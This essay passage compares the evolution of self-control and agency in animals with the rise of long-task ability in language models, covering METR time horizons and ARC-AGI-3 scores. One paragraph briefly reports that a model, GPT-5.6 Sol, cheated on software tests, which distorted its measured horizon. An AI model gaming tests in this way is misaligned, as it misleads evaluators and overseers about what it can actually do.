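For *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 mammals and birds from 36 species on two tasks that measure whether an animal can hold back a tempting action that won't work. Tomasello thinks early mammals gained this ability, among others, with their executive tier.

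One was a version of the hiding task that eight-month-old infants often fail, with food in one of three containers. After finding the food in the same container three times in a row, the animal watched the experimenter move it to another. The animal passed if it searched the new container first. In the other task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and for ten trials the animal had to keep going round to the end instead of bumping into the front.

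Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. Squaring the correlation shows that scores on one task account for only about 28% of the variation in scores on the other. This is some evidence that the two abilities share a cause, but a species could still be good at one task and poor at the other.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' average score across both tasks. Brain volume relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in that average. Asian elephants were the one exception, with the largest brains in the sample and the lowest score on the hiding task. Among primates, species that ate a wider range of foods did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not.

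MacLean and colleagues then used the scores of living primates to estimate those of their ancestors. The estimates suggest that self-control improved gradually in the lineage leading to apes, and that capuchin monkeys reached a similar level separately. However, the gradual pattern is partly a product of the method. Methods of this kind usually assume that a trait changes by many small amounts, so they estimate an ancestor's score as a weighted average of its descendants' scores. If one species scores 90% and its closest relative 50%, the method will put their common ancestor near 70%, even if the ancestor scored 50% and one lineage later jumped.

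The hiding task could also conceal a leap because each animal had one test trial, and a species' score was the percentage of its members that passed. A score of 60% might mean that every animal had moderate self-control, or that 60% of them had the ability and the rest didn't.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* suggests that the same scores could reflect a leap. An animal guessing among three containers would be right a third of the time. Monkeys and apes were the only group to do reliably better, so on this reading only they have self-control. But the comparison included just three bird species and one rodent, and with so few species it is hard to tell whether a group is guessing or moderately good.

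### Crows with small brains

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table shows their results beside some from MacLean and colleagues.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
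| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80% |
| Western scrub-jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

A gorilla's brain is about 94 times as large as a jackdaw's, yet the jackdaws scored slightly higher. Brain volume still predicted scores within birds, so it may matter among animals with similar brains but not across distant groups. The jackdaws' result counts against the idea that self-control appears once a brain passes a certain size. It doesn't rule out a threshold in something else, such as the number of neurons, which rises faster with brain size in some groups than in others.

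Kabadayi and colleagues also question what the tasks measure. They left out the hiding task partly because animals that searched the middle container counted as lacking self-control, even though those animals had never found food there and so had no habit to suppress. New Caledonian crows do better on that task after training in following human hands. On the cylinder task, four of the bird species in the earlier study improved over the ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about transparent surfaces. The ravens, crows and jackdaws all had experience of such surfaces.

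*Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) reports that cats can also match the apes and corvids, but that they did best on large cylinders and markedly worse on small ones. A difference between two species might therefore partly reflect the size of the equipment. Since chimpanzees and ravens both scored 100%, the task can't reveal any difference between them. Even a perfect score shows only that an animal can hold back a useless movement, which it could do without knowing how much it wants the food.

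### What can living animals tell us about their ancestors?

If mammals and birds both have an ability, either their last common ancestor had it or it evolved at least twice. Biologists usually choose between these histories by counting the changes each one requires and preferring the one with fewer.

Suppose researchers found planning in mammals and birds but not in the other main groups of living reptiles (lizards and their relatives, turtles, and crocodilians). If the common ancestor could plan, the ability must have evolved once and disappeared three times, for a total of four changes. Separate origins in mammals and birds would require only two changes, so they would be the simpler explanation.

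But counting treats gains and losses as equally likely, and a complicated ability is probably easier to lose than to gain. Suppose each of the three other groups had an independent 20% chance of losing planning. The chance that all three lost it is 0.2^3 = 0.8%. With these invented numbers, the early origin is the better explanation only if birds had less than about a 0.8% chance of evolving planning on their own. Nobody knows either probability, so the conclusion depends heavily on guesses.

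*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* sets a stricter test for a single origin, requiring species from several early branches of a group to have the ability and to produce it with brain mechanisms inherited from the same ancestral structure. Lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, have a forebrain region that receives sensory signals and controls movement, much as the mammalian cortex does. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek notes that this similarity could have evolved independently, but that the region's connections, cell structure and chemistry suggest a common inheritance.

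Birds, by contrast, have no six-layered prefrontal cortex. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain* identifies a different area, the caudolateral nidopallium, that may serve the same function. If crows plan with this area, their planning probably evolved separately from ours, at least in its advanced form.

If agency evolved twice, each origin could still have been sudden or gradual. But a leap that depended on one extraordinary accident would be less likely, and researchers would have two lineages in which to look for intermediate forms.

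### Is there a break between human and animal minds?

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue for a deep discontinuity between human minds and all others. They accept that animals remember particular events, keep track of what their actions lead to, and use this knowledge flexibly. In their view, only humans can reason about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

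Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. An animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees a pair of different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Several apes have managed this, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed by judging how much variety each display contains and picking the one whose variety is similar to the first display's.

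Entropy, a standard measure of variety, makes this idea precise. It is 0 bits if all the objects are the same and log₂(*n*) bits if there are *n* different ones, so 16 different icons have an entropy of 4 bits and 2 different icons have 1 bit. In a 2001 experiment, Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then cut the number of icons in the sample to 2. The people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the icons were the same, since the entropy was still 0, but fell to chance when the icons were different. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety, because 1 bit is closer to 0 than 4 bits is and so harder to tell apart from it.

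Penn and colleagues argue that language, reasoning about hidden causes and reasoning about other minds all require the ability to reason about relations between relations. They think it unlikely that humans evolved this ability separately for each, and propose a single "supermodule" that serves all three. So they predict that these abilities occur together and share a cause, which is what a leap would produce. They add that LISA, a computer model of such reasoning, needed quite specialised machinery, so a larger brain alone probably wouldn't be enough. But that is only modest evidence, because something that is hard for modellers to build may not have been equally hard to evolve.

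Even so, they expect that the human capacity evolved mostly in small steps, and they write that "All similarities and differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree". The break they describe is between living species. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that this break exists because all our closest relatives have died out. Suppose ten related species score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on some test. If the seven species that score from 30 to 90 become extinct, the survivors score 10, 20 and 100, and the last looks as if it had made a leap.

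Stone tools fill in a little of the gap. Our relatives were striking simple flakes at least 2.6 million years ago and shaping handaxes by about 1.7 million years ago. Preparing a stone so that a later blow would remove a flake of a chosen shape became common only around 300,000 years ago. Handaxes remained in use for more than a million years, so at least one intermediate level of skill was very stable. This counts somewhat against a leap in human planning, although people could have learned to make handaxes mainly by copying.

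Other replies question the evidence or the proposed cause. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*, reports that most of the published responses were vigorously opposed and that several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Suddendorf thinks it is premature to reduce the whole difference to one trait. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, finds the evidence about animals convincing but asks whether the difference comes from external symbols, such as words. If it does, much of the difference could have accumulated through culture with little change in the brain.

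Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they first had the kinds of experience that prepare children to do so. In 2015 Anna Smirnova, Wasserman and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed the pairs test after being trained only to match items that were alike. Penn and colleagues could still explain this by saying that the crows compared how much variety each pair contained. A stronger test would use relations that can't be matched by comparing variety, like the one between the bird and its nest.

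Even if Penn and colleagues are right, the break they propose came too late to be the origin of goal-directed action, because rats meet both of Dickinson's criteria for it. The break would be relevant to the origin of agency only if agency required something like the human ability to examine and revise one's own methods.

### New behaviour from old circuits

*Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes the evolution of behaviour as a long series of changes to feedback loops. The earliest loops kept conditions inside a cell within safe limits. Movement extended this control outside the body, because a hungry animal that moved at random would tend to end up somewhere with more food. Nervous systems then extended it further.

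The vertebrate midbrain shows how this could happen. In an early ancestor, a shadow falling on a patch of light-sensitive cells made the animal swim away. The patch later split into two, which became the eyes. Each eye sent signals to the opposite side of the midbrain, which drove movement on that side of the body, so a shadow on the left made the animal turn right. In early vertebrates, a modest change in wiring turned this escape circuit into one for approach. Another part of the midbrain developed connections that crossed back over, and these made the animal turn toward what it saw.

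Approaching things created a new problem. An animal can escape two predators in front of it by averaging its responses to them, but if it does the same with two pieces of food, it will swim between them and miss both. In lampreys, cells in the approach circuit suppress one another so that the animal heads for only one target. This is a kind of choice, though it doesn't require the animal to know what its movement will achieve.

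Cisek suggests that knowledge of the world could also have developed gradually. Early vertebrates probably learned their way around only while hungry and looking for food. If this learning became less dependent on hunger, the animal could build a map of its surroundings and use it later for whatever it needed. That would be a gradual route to goal-directed action, which depends on keeping knowledge of how to get something separate from how much the animal currently wants it. Cisek presents this as a plausible history, without direct evidence for each stage.

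He also argues that the brain has several systems for making decisions. The hypothalamus, the midbrain and the cortex select between different kinds of options, and their methods evolved at different times. If so, all of agency is unlikely to have a single structural cause.

But old parts can still do something new. Cisek thinks almost all the basic pieces of the mammalian brain existed half a billion years ago, yet mammals behave very differently from lampreys. He considers it unlikely that the human brain underwent a major redesign in the last few million years, after nearly a billion years of fairly continuous change. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the earlier record can't rule out an exception. Cisek leaves the question open. Penn and colleagues also think the human capacity builds on an older system, so they disagree with Cisek mainly about how different the addition was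 from what came before.

### Which findings would settle it?

The most useful study would give several separate tests to many closely related species and publish every animal's results. It should include reptiles, which have been neglected, and test young animals as well as adults. As *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens* points out, comparisons often rely on adults' average scores over a few trials, which don't show how an ability develops. Researchers could then look for gaps between species that remain after allowing for extinct species, and check whether one brain structure explains them.

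Many findings would affect only one of the two claims. In the table, agency means goal-directed action unless the row mentions planning.

| Possible finding | Late-arrival claim | Leap claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and lizards pass tests of both criteria, using circuits that they share with rats. | Strong evidence against it, because agency would be older than most complex intelligence in our lineage. | Little effect, because the first vertebrate agents could have arisen either way. |
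| Several early branches of a lineage behave in complex, flexible ways but fail good tests of agency, and only later branches pass. | Strong evidence for it in that lineage. | Little effect without information about intermediate forms. |
| Digger wasps keep working for prey that they no longer want. | Weak evidence for it, since wasps aren't our ancestors. | No effect. |
| Crows and mammals plan with circuits that evolved separately. | Some evidence that advanced planning came late in both lineages. | Evidence against a single unrepeatable leap, but each origin could have been abrupt. |
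| Closely related species pass nearly all the tests or nearly none. | No effect unless researchers can date the change. | Evidence for it, if extinction and the scoring method don't explain the gap. |
| Related species show many different combinations of the abilities, with scores at every level. | No effect. | Evidence against it, though later losses could produce some of the pattern. |
| One change in brain development adds or removes all the abilities together. | No effect unless researchers can date the change. | Strong evidence for it. |
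| Success on long plans jumps while reliability at each step rises smoothly. | No effect. | Evidence against it, because multiplication explains the jump. |
| Remains of extinct human relatives reveal a long series of intermediate planning skills. | Some evidence that elaborate planning came late. | Evidence against a leap in human planning, but not against an earlier leap to goal-directed action. |

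## Did artificial systems become capable before they became agents?

Biologists have to infer the order in which abilities evolved, but we have a written record of the order in which language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gained theirs. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, using a large share of everything people have written. By March 2023 this method, with some further training in following instructions, had produced OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write code, explain a joke and pass a simulated bar exam. It was much worse at working alone on projects with many steps, where it often lost track of what it was doing or repeated the same mistake.

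Models that could work alone for longer came afterwards. Developers let models practise tasks and rewarded success, a method called reinforcement learning. It works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers also gave models tools, such as the ability to run commands, and ways of keeping notes when a task involved more text than a model can process at once. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step.

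This resembles the intuition that intelligence comes first and agency later, at least if agency means carrying out long tasks toward a goal set by someone else. But older machines fit the opposite order. Around 1949 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small robots, each controlled by only two vacuum tubes, that steered around obstacles and headed for a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games, which pursued high scores but had learned nothing about the world outside the game. So language models became broadly competent before they could carry out long tasks, but AI as a whole did not follow that order.

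### The "agency gap"

Even today's artificial systems have very little agency by a definition that many biologists would accept. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place animals, robots and computer programs on a map with three axes: agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. Living things spread widely along the agency axis, while artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues call the large empty region beside that cluster the agency gap.

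They define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it maintains itself as an organised whole. This is close to minimal agency, the kind some biologists attribute to single cells. An organism continues to exist only because of what it does, whereas developers can copy, pause or restart a program without any loss to it. Developers also choose the program's objectives.

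Solé and colleagues propose a formal measure of this. Let *V* be the system's viability, or how far it is from irreversible collapse, and let *π* be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *J* is the total viability it can expect over some period if it follows that policy. Agency is then

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

which is how much the system's prospects change when its way of choosing actions changes. Suppose a bacterium can expect a total of 90 if it swims toward food and 40 if it swims at random. Its choices make a difference of 50. A chatbot whose servers keep running whether its answers are brilliant or useless might expect 100 either way, so its choices make a difference of 0.

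The measure has some odd consequences. A lion in a zoo, whose keepers feed it no matter what it does, would have far less agency than a wild lion with an identical brain. Someone deciding who should inherit her house is pursuing a goal, but her decision doesn't help her survive. And a company may withdraw a model that customers dislike, so the model's answers can affect how long it exists.

A bigger limitation is that better planning alone can't give a program much agency on this definition. A program could run a research project for a year and still have almost no agency if nothing it did affected its own survival. The map is therefore good evidence that powerful computation doesn't require self-maintenance, but it can't show when machines began to pursue goals. Chai and Railton, who treat agency as a profile of separate capacities, could rate the same program high on planning and low on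 freedom from outside control.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures what models do, regardless of whether they maintain themselves. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long skilled people take to finish each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

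A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented horizon of 60 minutes and *b* = 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, since 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. So a model with a horizon of an hour is reliable only on much shorter work.

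The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model keeps working. Models usually finish much faster than people, partly because they often write a whole program in one attempt. A task can also take people a long time because they have to look things up, and a model that has already learned the answers needs less persistence to finish it. A longer horizon is therefore only indirect evidence of agency. METR also doesn't test for goal-directed action as psychologists define it. Such a test would make the outcome worthless partway through and check whether the model stopped.

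In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, which is 206 times as long. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. Between publishing the two estimates, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. In a March post, METR (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes the overall trend.

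The uncertainty in the latest figures is a more serious problem. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four and a half months, the top of that range is almost a year and a half of progress ahead of the bottom. The model is above the earlier trend line, but Lee cautions that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

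METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR measured Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated, and considered neither figure reliable.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its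 staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models seem much better at reaching a goal someone has set for them than at deciding what would be worth doing, which is part of agency in any strong sense.

Results from ordinary work are also less impressive than the horizons suggest. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at only 23% of research tasks of that length in March 2026 and 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

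In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI. He calculates that the figure extrapolated from METR's benchmark is 33 times higher. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's human testers are new to each project and can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the field. The rest suggests that real projects, which have unclear aims and missing information, require something that well-defined tasks don't measure.

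The steady doubling of time horizons is hard to reconcile with a single leap. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up toward a fixed date. However, each horizon averages over many tasks, so a smooth rise could consist largely of sudden gains on particular tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

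### From 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9%

Progress looks far more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple but unfamiliar games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. This tests goal pursuit more directly than writing software does. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a model that wastes many actions scores poorly even if it finishes the game. People can solve all the games, though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

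When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's post on the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but doesn't claim that it has human-level general intelligence.

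Some of this abruptness depends on the scale, because growth that looks like a sudden jump in percentages can look steady in odds. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds are about 0.005 (1 to 199) for the 0.50% score, 0.43 for the July score and 1.68 for the September score. The odds grew 86-fold in roughly four months and then 3.9-fold in six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. However, the scores aren't really chances of success, and three results from different models can't establish a trend.

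The harness makes an even bigger difference. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. The lower score is still well above Astra's best result with the standard harness.

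TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading because Sol had used the standard harness.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Astra, both with the standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
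| Astra with the standard harness and with the Provider Adapter | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Sol with the standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 |

About 40% of the apparent jump in the last row comes from changing the harness. With the same harness, the jump is 54.9 points, which is still very large.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's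 results with Astra are consistent with this finding.

This resembles the idea that looping connections in early brains made goal-directed action possible by holding information from one moment to the next. In both cases, a change in how a system retains information could greatly extend what it can do. But the similarity is weak evidence about evolution, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning. Taking that reasoning away is more like injuring a brain than like returning to an ancestor that never had the ability.

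Astra's behaviour looks like planning. Its notes listed where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, it wrote programs to search for routes through a maze and predict where the patrols would go, then checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. That suggests performance improves fairly sharply within each game, even if the average over many games rises gradually. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, so success at them doesn't show that a model could manage goals in less structured settings.

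### An earlier dispute about sudden abilities

Researchers argued about similar jumps in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it, and listed dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the examples from one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores improved smoothly as models grew. A ten-step plan can also start to succeed quite suddenly even though each step becomes only slightly more reliable.

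Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, most networks either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and larger networks succeeded more often, so an average that rises smoothly with size could hide real jumps. The way performance is scored explains some of the jumps but not all. This research is mostly about skills such as arithmetic, so it can't establish whether agency arrives the same way.

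### Does the order of training tell us about evolution?

Language models learned from text that agents wrote. This text includes recipes, battle plans and explanations of why people did one thing instead of another, so a model can acquire a great deal of competence from creatures that already had goals. Early animals had nothing like this to learn from. GPT-4 became competent before it could work alone, but by then there had been billions of years of life and several thousand years of writing.

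Models trained on this text may have some agency, because so much of it describes people pursuing goals. GPT-4 could write a sensible plan for a project that it couldn't carry out. Perhaps it had no goal of its own, or perhaps it could pursue a goal for a few steps but then made a mistake it didn't detect. If the second explanation is right, longer time horizons mainly reflect better reliability, and there may have been no particular moment when these models became agents.

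Developers also chose to teach broad competence first, for good engineering reasons. Text was plentiful, and a model that can already write code will sometimes succeed at a programming task, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A model that starts by producing random characters would almost never succeed, so it would have very little to learn from. Evolution, by contrast, can't give an animal abilities just because its descendants might need them.

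Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, and an animal with broad knowledge but no ability to act on it would starve. A language model that can't act for itself can still be useful, because a company supplies the electricity and a person decides what to do with its answers. Kulveit and Hadshar's suggestion that animals often lack the resources for more agency is also hard to apply to language models, since investors can pay for a model's extra computation years before it earns anything.

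Language models show that a system can have broad competence without being able to pursue long tasks on its own. This counts against the view that the two must always develop together. It is weak evidence about whether they developed separately in animals, which had to feed themselves as they evolved and had no human text to learn from. Researchers could run a closer test by simulating organisms that must find their own energy and survive to reproduce, then tracking whether varied, flexible behaviour appears before the ability to act on an outcome's current value. But they would have to choose the environment, and a different choice might reverse the order.
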